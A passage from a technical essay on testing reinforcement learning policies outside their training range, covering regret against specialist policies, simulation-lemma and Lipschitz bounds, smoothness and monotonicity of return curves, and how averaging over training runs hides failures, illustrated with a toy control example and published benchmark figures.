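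In one task, the policy sets how strongly bacteria express a foreign gene. Protein yield is low when expression is too weak, and also when it is so strong that it overloads the cell. The position and height of the peak both depend on θ, which makes raw yields hard to compare. Kobiela and colleagues therefore report normalised regret, the shortfall from the optimal yield divided by the optimal yield, for 1,000 values of θ. Regret was low in the last three experiments. The policy always made the same first choice because it had no results to learn from.

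Some of the regret in the first experiment is therefore unavoidable for a policy that doesn't know θ. The same is true of policy A in the object example. At θ = 3, its cost is 5 and the specialist's is 1. The whole regret of 4 comes from the first push, which policy A has to make before it can know the motor's strength. The specialist's cost is a fair measure of the task's difficulty, but a hard standard for a policy that has to find out θ on its own.

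The second task is to design a genetic oscillator, a ring of three genes that each repress the next, to run at a target frequency. Kobiela and colleagues trained four oracle policies, each at a single known θ. One θ was at the centre of the training range, one on its boundary and two at opposite corners. The ordinary policy came close to the oracle's reward at three of these values and fell short at one corner. The oracles did not always reach a reward near 1, the level of a fully working design. Where an oracle falls short, a low reward is at least partly due to the task, which the raw reward alone would not have shown.

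Kobiela and colleagues think the shortfall at the corner probably came from having fewer training examples nearby. The range has four dimensions, so a small box centred on a corner has only one sixteenth of its volume inside the range. But the opposite corner has just as few training examples nearby, and the policy did well there, so this can't be the whole explanation. None of the four oracles was outside the training range. The same design would work outside it, but each new θ would need its own oracle.

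### Tasks built around a known optimum

Another option is to construct the task so that the best action is known from the start. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate each task together with its optimal policy, a fixed neural network that gives the correct action in any state. An action a with N components gets a score based on its distance from the optimal action a*:

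score = 1 − (1/N) Σ |a_i − a*_i|.

The best possible score is 1 in every state, so no specialist is needed. During training, all state variables lie between 0 and 1, so the states form a square in two dimensions and a hypercube in more. For the test, Pleiss and colleagues drew states from this region and from five layers around it, each extending the region by another 20 per cent of its original width. They used three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, with ten seeds each.

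The score was lower than in the training region by an average of 1.38 per cent in the nearest layer and 5.10 per cent in the farthest. Results varied a lot between experiments, with standard deviations of 1.90 and 4.70. The drops are larger than they look, because a policy that always chooses the middle action scores 0.75 on average in the training region. For an agent that starts at 0.95, a 5 per cent drop removes about a quarter of its advantage over that policy.

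Agents that did better in the training region tended to lose more performance outside it, with a correlation of 0.66. Part of this is probably the effect of chance performance that Kirk and colleagues warn about, since an agent that has learned little already performs near chance and has little performance to lose.

These tests keep the environment's parameters fixed and put the agent in states it could never reach in training. The results are therefore evidence about extrapolation, in the sense of Witty and colleagues, but not about how the policy would perform with a heavier car or a stronger motor. To test those changes, the designers would need the optimal policy at each parameter setting θ.

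Even when the optimum is known, a task can become easier outside the training region without any change in the best possible score. Far outside that region, the optimal action may be at one end of its allowed range. An agent that cuts off its actions at the same limits can then choose the optimal action without much skill, and Pleiss and colleagues advise caution with such agents.

Averages can also be misleading. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) measures algorithms against a certified optimum. For several combinations of task type and algorithm, some results were orders of magnitude further from the optimum than a slightly imperfect policy would be, and the means did not fully reflect this.

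### Imperfect specialists

For most realistic tasks, nobody can calculate J*, and the specialist is itself a trained network that may perform badly. Packer and colleagues found that policies trained on varied settings sometimes did better at the default values than policies trained only there, possibly because the variation made training more stable. On Hopper, EPOpt-PPO succeeded 58.62 per cent of the time when trained and tested at the default values, with a standard deviation of 47.51 across five runs, and 80.78 per cent of the time when trained and tested on the Random version. Regret calculated from those default specialists could easily be negative, which is impossible for true regret.

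Specialists' scores also vary between seeds. A2C's default score on MountainCar has a standard deviation of 11.38 points over five runs, so the standard error of the mean is about 5 points. This is more than the 4.3-point difference between its default and in-range scores.

These are good reasons not to treat the estimate as exact, but it can still be useful as a bound. Write Ĵ(θ) for the expected return of the best specialist that anyone has found at θ. It can't exceed J*(θ), so

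Ĵ(θ) − J(π, θ) ≤ regret(π, θ).

If a policy succeeds 40 per cent of the time with a heavy load and some specialist succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the regret is at least 45 points. A better specialist could only raise that figure, so a lower bound is enough to show that the policy is responsible for some of the failures. If the specialist also succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the match doesn't show that the policy is good, because the specialist may have failed to learn. A larger gap at one value of θ than at another also doesn't show that regret grew, because the specialist at that value may have trained better.

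A tester can tighten the bound by testing every specialist at every value and using the best result at each. With 20 specialists and 20 values, this takes 400 tests but no further training. The tester should then rerun the best specialist for each value on new episodes, as with the worst setting in a worst-case test. The best specialist's score is closer to the difficulty of the task than the average specialist's, which shows what the same training method would typically have achieved if the developer had known θ in advance.

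Planning can replace training if the tester has the simulator. *Tape* (2026) is a benchmark built on cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule, which corresponds to θ. Some targets are impossible to reach under some rules, even for a planner that knows everything, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the policy failed to work out the rule. The reference planner tries random sequences of actions under the true rule, but its search is limited. A longer search might find better sequences, so its success rate is also only a lower bound on what is possible.

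To show that a policy is good, a tester needs an upper limit on how well any policy could do. Physics sometimes sets one, such as the greatest distance the object can move in one step. Success rates can't exceed 100 per cent, so a policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has a regret of at most 5 points, which the tester can work out without a specialist. The uncertainty about regret matters most for middling and low scores. PPO's in-range score of 84.12 per cent on MountainCar allows a regret of up to 16 points, but the true regret is close to zero if about 16 per cent of those settings are impossible within 110 steps.

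## Whether behaviour changes smoothly and in one direction as the parameter moves

A tester can measure a policy's return at only some values of θ, but the machine's actual θ may lie between or beyond them. An average over the tested values doesn't show how the return changes from one value to the next, because it ignores their order. Suppose policy E has returns of 90, 85, 80, 50 and 45 at five increasing masses, and policy F has returns of 90, 45, 85, 50 and 80. The two have the same mean, worst case and tail average. For a mass halfway between the two lightest, about 87 is a reasonable guess for policy E, but the results for policy F give little basis for a guess.

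Two properties of the return curve, which plots a policy's expected return against θ, would justify guessing the return at untested values from test results. If the curve is smooth, meaning here that a small change in θ changes the return only a little, the return at a tested value approximates the return at nearby values, including those just past the last tested one. If the curve is monotone, the return only falls or only rises as θ increases. A robot that copes with 10 kilograms, and whose return only falls with heavier loads, would also cope with every lighter load.

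The behaviour curve plots something the policy does, such as its push in a fixed state, and its shape can be very different from that of the return curve. In the example of the object on a line, the policy u = −x doesn't receive θ, so its push at x = 1 is −1 whatever the motor's strength. Its behaviour curve is flat even where its cost is infinite. A policy with gain 1/θ pushes four times as hard at θ = 0.5 as at θ = 2, yet its cost is 1 at both.

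### How far the return can move

Theoretical work usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. Now suppose that a change from θ to θ′ alters the probabilities of the next states by at most ε in total absolute difference, whatever the present state and action. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the effect on a fixed policy's return:

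|J(π, θ) − J(π, θ′)| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

The bound holds because a total difference of ε moves at most ε/2 of the probability from some next states to others. The return from the next state onwards is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this move changes its expected value by at most ε/(2(1 − γ)). This change comes one step ahead, so it is discounted by γ. The same can happen at every later step, and the discounted weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the three factors gives the bound, γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

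With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.001 limits the change to a useful 4.95 points out of 100, but an ε of 0.02 limits it only to 99, which rules out almost nothing. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the lemma as a way to judge how far a policy's return in a learned model can differ from its return in the real environment. The square of 1/(1 − γ) is the main obstacle there too.

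Part of the problem is that the bound is loose for larger changes. Take a robot that earns 1 point per step until it falls and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 100 if it never falls. If it has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step, ε is 0.02 and the return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.3. The loss of 49.7 points is the largest possible for this ε. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tight bound and shows that the classic bound is its best linear approximation when the change is close to zero. But even a tight bound can't rule out a large loss here, because a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step can halve the return.

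The change in probabilities also matters only in states that the policy reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a version of the lemma that averages this change over those states, but its constant is twice as large. In that version, a patch of ice that the robot never crosses has no effect on the bound.

### Distances instead of probabilities

For the object on a line, the simulation lemma is useless even for tiny changes in θ. A push of −1 from x = 1 takes the object to 0 if θ = 1 and to −0.001 if θ = 1.001. These positions are almost the same, but each has a probability of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The total absolute difference is therefore 2, the maximum, and the bound is 9,900 points on a 100-point scale. The same happens with any deterministic dynamics, because the bound depends on how often the next states differ, not on how far apart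 they are.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, work with distances. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most Ld. They treat all random events as numbers drawn before the episode starts, so the next state is a fixed function of the state, the action and those numbers. Write L₁ and L₂ for this function's constants with respect to state and action, L_π for the policy's constant and L_r for the reward's. If two copies of the environment are a distance d apart, one step can widen the gap to at most νd, where

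ν = L₁ + L₂L_π.

Suppose a new θ also moves every next state by up to ζ. Starting from no gap, the two copies are at most ζ apart after one step, ζ(1 + ν) after two, and ζ(ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1) after t. For an episode that ends at step T, the return therefore changes by at most

L_r ζ Σ γ^t (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1), summed over t = 0 to T.

If the episode never ends, this sum is finite only when γν is below 1, and the bound is then L_r ζγ/((1 − γ)(1 − γν)). When γν is 1 or more, the gap can grow at least as fast as discounting shrinks its effect.

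Wang and colleagues checked the effect in a simulation with episodes of 128 steps and no discounting. Shifting every transition by 1 produced a gap of 11 between training and test rewards, and shifting every transition by 1,000 produced a gap of 73,300. When they shifted only the starting state by the same amounts, the gap stayed between 0.48 and 0.66. This fits the derivation, since shifting the transitions adds a new error at every step, whereas shifting the starting state adds only one.

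The bound can be far too pessimistic for a policy that corrects its own errors. In the object example with θ = 1 and gain k = 1, all three constants in ν are 1, so ν = 2 and the bound grows without limit. But the policy's push cancels the error instead of adding to it, so one step multiplies any gap by L = |1 − θk|, which is 0 here. Replacing ν with L changes the condition to γL < 1. Without discounting, this becomes L < 1, which holds exactly when θk is between 0 and 2, the same range in which the cost is finite. Calculating L for a neural network requires detailed knowledge of both the network and the dynamics, and a tester rarely has both.

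Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure the change in dynamics by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the push from x = 1 it is 0.001 instead of 2. The part of their bound that concerns dynamics is

H² L_s (L_p + 1) W,

where H is the number of steps, W is the largest Wasserstein distance between the old and new transitions, L_s is a Lipschitz constant for the values of states and L_p limits how fast the two environments drift apart. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the bound, which is much better than exponential growth.

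However, this growth is slow partly because Qian and colleagues assume that each step adds at most L_p W to the distance between the state distributions. At θ = 2.5, the policy u = −x sends the object to distances of 1.5, 2.25 and 3.38 from zero, while at θ = 1 the object stays at zero after the first push. The gap grows by half at every step, so L_p would have to be very large for the assumption to hold over long episodes. Their bound also concerns the values of the policy's actions if the policy behaved optimally afterwards, so it doesn't directly limit a return curve.

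These results require the next state to change gradually with the present state or with θ. Wang and colleagues point out that transitions between discrete states are not gradual, so their theorem doesn't cover them. A walking robot's contact with the ground may also break this requirement, because a slight drop in friction can make a foot slip instead of hold.

### Smooth up to the point of failure

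With k = 1, the cost for the object on a line is J = 1/(θ(2 − θ)) for θ between 0 and 2, and infinite elsewhere.

| θ | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 1.8 | 2.78 |
| 1.9 | 5.26 |
| 1.99 | 50.3 |
| 2 or more | infinite |

The curve has no jumps or corners between θ = 0 and θ = 2. At the edge of the training range, θ = 1.5, the cost is rising by 1.78 per unit of θ. A tester who extended the curve at that slope would predict a cost of 2.2 at θ = 2, where the policy fails completely. So smoothness helps predict the cost outside the range only if something also limits the slope there, and the slope inside the range does not limit it.

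The curve isn't monotone either, but its U shape is almost as useful. If the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises, the cost between two tested values can't exceed the higher of the costs at those values. Tests at 0.2 and 1.8, with a cost of 2.78 each, would therefore show that the cost is no higher than 2.78 anywhere between them. The tester would need some reason, such as the physics of the task, to believe the curve has only one lowest point.

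A curve that is monotone inside the training range can also change direction just outside it. In the earlier version with a start at 3 and a limited motor, the cost falls throughout the training range, but the policy also fails at θ = 2. Testing only inside the range would wrongly suggest that a stronger motor is always safe.

### When the actuator reverses

When θ is negative, the motor moves the object the wrong way, so the policy u = −x drives it away from zero and has infinite cost. The right gain at θ = −1 is −1. No single gain k works at both θ = 1 and θ = −1, because θk has to be positive. The average of the two right gains is 0, which leaves the object where it is.

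Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark around this problem. A hidden parameter reverses the effect of the actions in some tasks and swaps two control channels in others. They call these tasks non-overlapping because any policy with neither memory nor knowledge of the parameter must do noticeably worse than the best possible policy at some setting. In the overlapping tasks, such as walking under varying gravity and actuator strength, a single policy of this kind can do well at every setting.

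Every method was trained on 20 settings per task, with ten training runs per method. It was then tested on those settings, on 20 new ones within the training range and on 20 outside it. The table gives returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and pooled across the three sets of settings.

| Method | Information about θ | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.71 | 0.41 |
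| Concat | true value as an input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Amago | memory of the episode | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Benad and colleagues' method | estimate from recent steps | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomisation does about as well as Concat on the overlapping tasks and much worse on the others. The difficulty of those other tasks can't explain the gap, because the other methods score at least 0.73 on them. But the pooled scores mix familiar and unfamiliar settings, so they measure how much performance drops when the policy doesn't know θ, not how much it drops when the policy extrapolates. A reversal also has only two settings, so it can't show whether behaviour changes smoothly. The benchmark does include tasks with continuous parameters in which the required direction of the action changes from one region to another.

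Memory solves the problem in the object example. At θ = −1, policy A's first push sends the object from 1 to 2 and the second brings it to zero, for a cost of 5. Its cost formula, 1 + (1 − θ)², still holds at every θ except 0, where the motor does nothing and no policy can succeed. The cost is therefore close to 2 just either side of 0 and infinite at 0, and a grid that steps from −0.1 to 0.1 would miss the failure. With a real motor the failure would cover a wider region, since at θ = 0.01 policy A has to push with a force of 99.

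### Policies that receive θ

If the policy receives θ as an input, it can adjust its gain to match, and the ideal gain is 1/θ. Suppose the trained policy has the ideal gain at both ends of the training range, 2 at θ = 0.5 and 0.67 at θ = 1.5, and its gain varies linearly between them, so k = (8 − 4θ)/3.

| θ | Gain on the line | Cost | Cost with a fixed gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
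| 1 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1.9 | 0.13 | 2.26 | 5.26 |
| 2 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 2.5 | −0.67 | infinite | infinite |

Within the training range, the cost never exceeds 1.13. At θ = 2 the policy stops pushing, and at 2.5 it pushes the wrong way, which multiplies the object's distance from zero by 2.67 at every step. Yet its behaviour changes smoothly and always in the same direction as the ideal gain, so the policy would pass a test of either property at every value of θ.

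Neural networks can fail in a similar way. As Benad and colleagues explain, a network made of the common ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges. The number of pieces is finite, so as θ increases, the output eventually stays on one straight line. Suppose such a network computes the gain in the object example. If the line slopes, the gain eventually becomes negative or far too large. If the line is level at a positive k, the policy fails at θ = 2/k, and if it is level at 0 or below, the policy has already failed. Such a policy must therefore fail at some θ, though we can't tell from this argument how far outside the training range that is.

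Giving such a policy a false value of θ can help. If a faulty sensor never reads above 1.5, the straight-line policy works up to θ = 3. At θ = 2.5 it uses a gain of 0.67, and its cost is 1.8 instead of infinite. A similar limit made policy B worse than policy A, whose rule was ideal at every θ. The straight-line rule is wrong outside the training range, so the policy does better when the sensor keeps it from applying the rule there.

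Something like this may have happened in *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a "universal policy" that receives the current state and θ, and a separate network that estimates θ from the last few states and actions. The estimates worked badly at first because the network had learned only from episodes in which the policy had the true θ. The researchers then added episodes in which the policy acted on the network's mistaken estimates, and after three to five rounds the combination did almost as well as the policy with the true θ.

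In the out-of-range test, the policy had to swing up a pole with a weight at its tip. Training used poles of 0.2 to 0.8 metres and weights of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. The test doubled the width of each range by increasing length and weight together, up to 1.4 metres and 1.9 kilograms. Outside the training range, the policy did significantly better with estimated values than with the true ones, although Yu and colleagues had treated its performance with the true values as an informal upper limit.

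They suggest that the estimating network had learned to vary its estimates over time, in effect switching the policy between behaviours it had already learned. The object example suggests a simpler possibility, that the estimates stayed close to the training range and so kept the policy from receiving unfamiliar inputs. A record of the estimates during the test would help to separate the two, since only the first explanation requires them to vary within an episode. The test also followed only a single line through the possible combinations, and a long pole with a light weight might have given a different result. Still, the result agrees with the racing experiment by Grooten and colleagues, in which policies that received the true specifications of unusual cars did worse on two of the three tracks.

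In the same study, return dropped inside the training range. A one-legged robot trained with friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0 performed well only from about 0.6 upwards, even when it received the true coefficient. Averaging over the range or testing only at 0.7 and 0.9 would have hidden the drop.

### When theory predicts the shape

Yu and colleagues first tried to train separate policies for different dynamics and merge them into one. This worked poorly because a small change in θ sometimes required a drastically different policy, which means the ideal behaviour need not change smoothly with θ.

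Behaviour also need not move in one direction as θ rises, but Topkis's theorem, from operations research, gives a condition under which the best action does. Suppose that raising θ never makes a larger action less attractive compared with a smaller one. A larger action that was at least as good as a smaller one then stays at least as good, so the best action never has to become smaller. Under the reversed condition, it never has to become larger.

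In the object example, the ideal push gets weaker as the motor gets stronger, but the reversed condition doesn't hold. From x = 1 with θ = 0.5, a push of −0.4 leaves the object at 0.8 and a push of −0.8 leaves it at 0.6, so the stronger push is better by 0.28 in squared distance. At θ = 1, the same pushes leave it at 0.6 and 0.2, and the stronger push's advantage grows to 0.32. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the ideal behaviour to move in one direction. The theorem also applies only to the best action, which a trained policy may not choose.

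If theory gives the shape of a function that a network must learn, a developer can build that shape into training. Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025) do this in *Convex is Back* for agents that can't observe the true state and instead track a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The best achievable return is a convex function of the belief, meaning that between any two points on its graph, it never rises above the straight line joining them. The researchers forced or encouraged the network's estimates of this return to be convex, hoping the network would extrapolate better.

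Koutas and colleagues ran one of their tests on the Tiger problem, in which the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and decides when to open one. They trained agents at one listening accuracy and tested them at others. For training accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the convex shape made no noticeable difference. They explain that the ideal switching points, where the agent should stop listening and open a door, move only a small distance as the accuracy changes, so the agents had little to extrapolate. They do report that convexity can substantially improve performance overall, especially outside the training distribution.

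### Testing a curve

In most tasks, no theory predicts how behaviour changes with θ, so the tester has to measure it. The tester should choose the grid, the number of episodes and the expected direction of change before seeing any results. The grid should include both ends of the training range and continue outwards until the policy fails or θ reaches a physical limit. For a quantity such as mass, equal ratios between grid points usually make more sense than equal steps, because an extra kilogram matters more to a light robot than to a heavy one.

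The spacing needed between tested values depends on how fast the return can change. If the physics limits that change to at most L points per unit of θ, the return between two tested values a distance h apart is at least the average of the returns at those values minus Lh/2. With L = 50, h = 0.2 and returns of 80 at both points, the return between them is at least 75. L has to come from outside the test, because the test can miss a narrow dip between two grid points. Certificates at grid points can miss such a dip too.

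Next, the tester runs many episodes at each value of θ. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, the mean over 100 episodes has a standard error of 2. Using the same starting states and random events at every value usually makes the estimated differences between neighbouring values more precise, because chance then tends to raise or lower both means together.

To look for jumps, the tester finds the largest change in mean score between neighbouring parameter values. A grid of 20 values has 19 such changes. If the episodes are independent, each mean has a standard error of 2 points and the true curve is flat, the largest change will exceed about 8.5 points in at most 5 per cent of tests. When it is larger than that, the tester can add a value in the middle of the interval. A change of 20 points will split into two of about 10 if the slope is steady, but nearly all of it will stay in one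 half if there is a jump, however often the tester divides the interval.

Repeated halving finds the failure point. Suppose the policy succeeds at θ = 1.5 and fails at 2.5. The tester tries 2, keeps the half with a success at one end and a failure at the other, and repeats the process on that half. Ten halvings reduce the interval from a width of 1 to about 0.001.

The answer depends on what counts as failure. For the policy u = −x, the cost is finite up to θ = 2, but at 1.99 the object's distance from zero shrinks by only 1 per cent per step, so the object needs 459 steps to get within 0.01 of zero. If failure means not getting that close within a 200-step episode, the policy fails at any θ above about 1.977.

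Halving also can't correct a chance error, because the tester never returns to a discarded half. If each decision has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that ten independent decisions are all right is only 60 per cent. Reducing the error to 0.5 per cent per decision raises this to 95 per cent, but that takes more episodes the closer the success rate is to the threshold. If the policy fails, recovers and fails again as θ increases, halving finds only one of the failure points, so the tester should run the coarse grid first.

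To test for monotonicity, the tester finds the monotone sequence closest to the results, measured by the sum of squared differences. Suppose the tester expects returns to fall as mass increases, and the returns at five increasing masses are 90, 85, 60, 72 and 40. The rise from 60 to 72 breaks the pattern. The closest sequence that never rises replaces both values with their average, giving 90, 85, 66, 66 and 40. The sum of squared differences is 6² + 6² = 72.

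Whether 72 is large depends on the sampling error. The tester can treat the fitted curve as the truth, add random errors of the measured size, refit a monotone curve and repeat this many times. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 6 at each point, a distance of 72 or more occurs roughly one time in ten, so the rise may well be due to chance. With a standard error of 2, such a distance almost never occurs. For a U-shaped cost, the tester can fit a falling part and a rising part in the same way. Each trained policy is best tested separately, because averaging over training runs can hide a jump.

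### Robust policies whose behaviour jumps

Some policies are robust because their behaviour doesn't change smoothly. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar et al. (2020) trained agents to solve a task in several distinct ways in a single environment. In a new environment, which might have an obstacle or a failed motor, the agent tries each solution for one episode and keeps the best. If the shortest path through a forest is blocked, for example, the agent may need a completely different path because a slight change to the original may not help. This isn't strictly a test of a frozen policy, because the agent uses results from the new environment to choose a solution. But a policy with memory could switch similarly within an episode.

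A sudden switch in behaviour need not cause a jump in the return curve. Suppose an agent in the object example knows θ and chooses between gains of 1 and 0.4. The lower gain is better above θ = 1.43, so the agent's push at x = 1 jumps from −1 to −0.4 there. Both gains have a cost of 1.22 at that point, so the return curve has a corner but no jump. This agent works up to θ = 5, while the straight-line policy, whose behaviour is smooth and monotone, fails at θ = 2. Robustness therefore requires neither smooth nor monotone behaviour, and the two together don't guarantee it.

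The shape of the return curve is also an unreliable sign of robustness. The fixed gain of 1 is robust over most of the interval from 0 to 2, even though its cost falls and then rises. With a fixed gain of 2, the cost rises smoothly and steadily from θ = 0.5 onwards, but the policy fails at θ = 1, which is inside the training range. A jump in the return can be acceptable if the return is still high enough on the lower side of the jump.

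The shape of the curves still helps the tester decide what to test next. A steep section of the return curve needs a finer grid. If the return rises where the tester expected it to fall, the task may have become easier, which the tester can check by comparing the policy with specialists. If a policy receives θ and its behaviour curve is flat, it is probably ignoring θ in that state, even if its returns are good. If the behaviour jumps, the tester should find out what happens when the policy switches at the wrong moment, because Benad and colleagues warn that a small error in estimating θ can trigger the wrong behaviour. For the agent with two gains, using 1 instead of 0.4 at θ = 1.5 raises the cost only from 1.19 to 1.33, but for a motor that may be reversed, choosing the wrong sign sends the object away from zero.

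## How differences between training runs hide behind the mean

A return curve describes one trained policy, but most papers publish an average over several training runs. The average describes all the runs if their curves are similar, but otherwise it may not match the curve of any policy they produced.

Suppose three training runs for the object on a line differ only in random seed and end with gains k of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The table gives the cost of each policy.

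| θ | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 | Policies that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 3 of 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 3 of 3 |
| 1.8 | 1.62 | 2.78 | 25.3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1.9 | 2.02 | 5.26 | infinite | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 2.78 | infinite | infinite | 1 of 3 |
| 2.2 | 25.3 | infinite | infinite | 1 of 3 |
| 2.3 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0 of 3 |

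The three policies have average costs of 1.19, 1.22 and 1.33 over the three in-range values of θ, and a developer would probably accept any of them. At θ = 1.9, one works well (its failure point is 2.22), one is close to failing (2.00) and one has failed (1.82).

### Why runs separate outside the range

A training algorithm adjusts the policy only in response to what happens inside the training range. If two policies perform almost equally well there, which one a run produces depends largely on chance. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the objective don't single out one policy.

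In the object example, with θ spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the lowest average cost for a fixed gain is 1.091, at a gain of about 0.94. Every gain from 0.86 to 1.01 comes within 1 per cent of that cost. Across this range of gains, the value of θ at which the policy fails drops from 2.33 to 1.98, so two policies with nearly the same training cost can differ in whether they work at θ = 2.

A long enough in-range test could still tell two fixed gains apart, because their costs differ slightly, but it can't always distinguish policies that receive θ as an input. Suppose one run learns the straight-line gain from the previous section at every θ, and another learns it only up to θ = 1.5 and keeps the gain constant from there. The two policies are identical throughout the training range, yet one fails at θ = 2 and the other at θ = 3. Neural networks have many thousands of weights and can differ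 outside the range in far more ways. The 1,000 curve-fitting networks trained by Kutz and colleagues differed in this way.

An average over runs can also make failure look gradual. Take eleven runs with gains of 0.90, 0.92 and so on up to 1.10. Their mean success rate is 100 per cent below θ = 1.82 and 0 from 2.22 onwards. Between those values it falls in eleven steps of about 9 points, which look like a gentle slope when plotted on an ordinary grid. At θ = 2 the mean is 45 per cent because five of the policies always succeed and six never do.

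Averaging the costs causes the opposite problem. At θ = 1.9, the policy with k = 1.1 moves the object 9 per cent further from zero at each step, and its cost over a 200-step episode is about 5 × 10¹⁵. The mean cost of the three policies in the table is therefore also in the quadrillions, although two of them bring the object to zero.

### Spread in a published benchmark

The results of Packer and colleagues show the same pattern in some tasks. The table gives the mean success rate of feed-forward networks and its standard deviation over five runs, in per cent.

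| Task | A2C, in range | A2C, out of range | PPO, in range | PPO, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.00 ± 0 | 93.63 ± 9.30 | 100.00 ± 0 | 86.20 ± 12.60 |
| MountainCar | 84.10 ± 1.25 | 89.72 ± 0.65 | 84.12 ± 0.84 | 90.21 ± 0.37 |
| Acrobot | 72.88 ± 0.74 | 66.56 ± 0.52 | 72.78 ± 0.44 | 64.93 ± 1.05 |
| Pendulum | 99.86 ± 0.14 | 90.27 ± 3.07 | 31.80 ± 40.11 | 0 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 91.96 ± 8.60 | 40.54 ± 8.34 | 95.02 ± 2.96 | 38.51 ± 15.13 |
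| Hopper | 11.00 ± 7.01 | 1.63 ± 2.77 | 39.68 ± 16.69 | 10.36 ± 6.79 |

CartPole is the clearest case. Every run of both algorithms balanced the pole in every in-range test episode, and the policies trained at the default values also performed perfectly there. Tests on familiar settings could not have ranked these runs, but their out-of-range scores differ by many points.

The random seed may not be the only cause of the differences between runs. Each of the five runs repeated the hyperparameter search, and on CartPole several settings may have tied at 100 per cent. The runs could then have ended up with different learning rates as well as different initial weights. This is still underspecification, since the in-range score didn't determine which setting to keep. But rerunning one fixed setting with new seeds might produce a smaller spread.

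In seven of the twelve pairs of results, the spread is smaller outside the training range than inside it. Sometimes this is because nearly every policy failed, as with PPO on Pendulum and both algorithms on Hopper. On MountainCar, the unfamiliar settings were probably easy enough for any trained policy to climb the hill. Acrobot is better counter-evidence, because its scores are well away from 0 and 100 and the A2C runs still agree to within about half a point.

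Results differ most between runs where some policies fail and others succeed. In the object example, all three policies succeed at θ = 1.5 and all three fail at 2.5, so a tester who tried only those two values would see no difference in success between runs. Similar results far outside the training range may mean only that the test was too hard for every policy.

### Working back from a mean and a standard deviation

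On MountainCar, Packer and colleagues report an out-of-range score of 15.86 ± 31.71 for PPO with a recurrent network, which has memory. The score is a mean success rate over five runs, and almost certainly none of them scored close to 16. The figures can't be read as a typical value and a margin of error, because that range would include negative success rates.

Write x₁ to x₅ for the scores and m for their mean. The population formula for the standard deviation divides the sum of squared differences by 5. If the result is 2m, then

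(x₁² + … + x₅²)/5 − m² = 4m²,

so the sum of the squares is 25m². The square of the sum is also 25m², because the five scores add up to 5m. For numbers that can't be negative, the sum of the squares equals the square of the sum only if at most one of them is above zero. One run therefore scored 5m, or about 79, and the other four scored 0.

This is an inference, because the paper doesn't say which formula it uses. The conclusion hardly changes with the other common formula, which divides by 4 instead of 5. One run would then have scored about 72 or 73, and the other four would have totaled about 7 points.

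Another entry in the same tables suggests that the standard deviations were calculated by dividing by 5 rather than 4. On CartPole, RL²-A2C has an in-range score of 0.06 ± 0.12. With 1,000 test episodes in each of five runs, a mean of 0.06 per cent is three successes in 5,000 episodes. If all three came from one run, dividing by 5 gives the reported deviation of 0.12. Dividing by 4 can only give 0.13, 0.09 or 0.05, depending on how the three successes are spread across the runs.

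The four zeros on MountainCar probably have little to do with leaving the training range. The out-of-range score is a geometric mean of three success rates, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. The recurrent PPO policies trained on varied cars all did about equally well within the training range, at 63.36 ± 0.74. The zeros likely come from the policies trained on the default car, which never got it to the top within 110 steps in any of the five runs.

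In the run near 79, a policy that never succeeded with the default car must have succeeded at least half the time with unfamiliar ones, because a geometric mean of 79 requires all three success rates to be at least 50 per cent. This result is stranger, but it is possible if the policy was merely slow, since a car with a stronger push gets up the hill in fewer steps.

The hyperparameter search may have produced the difference between 79 and 0. The search covered nine settings for PPO and kept the one that scored highest on the default car. If the highest score was 0, all nine settings scored 0, and the scores gave no basis for choosing among them. The published mean of 15.86 may therefore depend on how the software broke ties.

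Less extreme figures can also hide a failed run. EPOpt-PPO with a feed-forward network scored 54.72 ± 27.57 out of range on Pendulum. Four runs at about 68 and one at 0 would give almost exactly these numbers, but so could other combinations. Listing the five individual scores would take hardly more space than a mean and a deviation, and would show which combination occurred.

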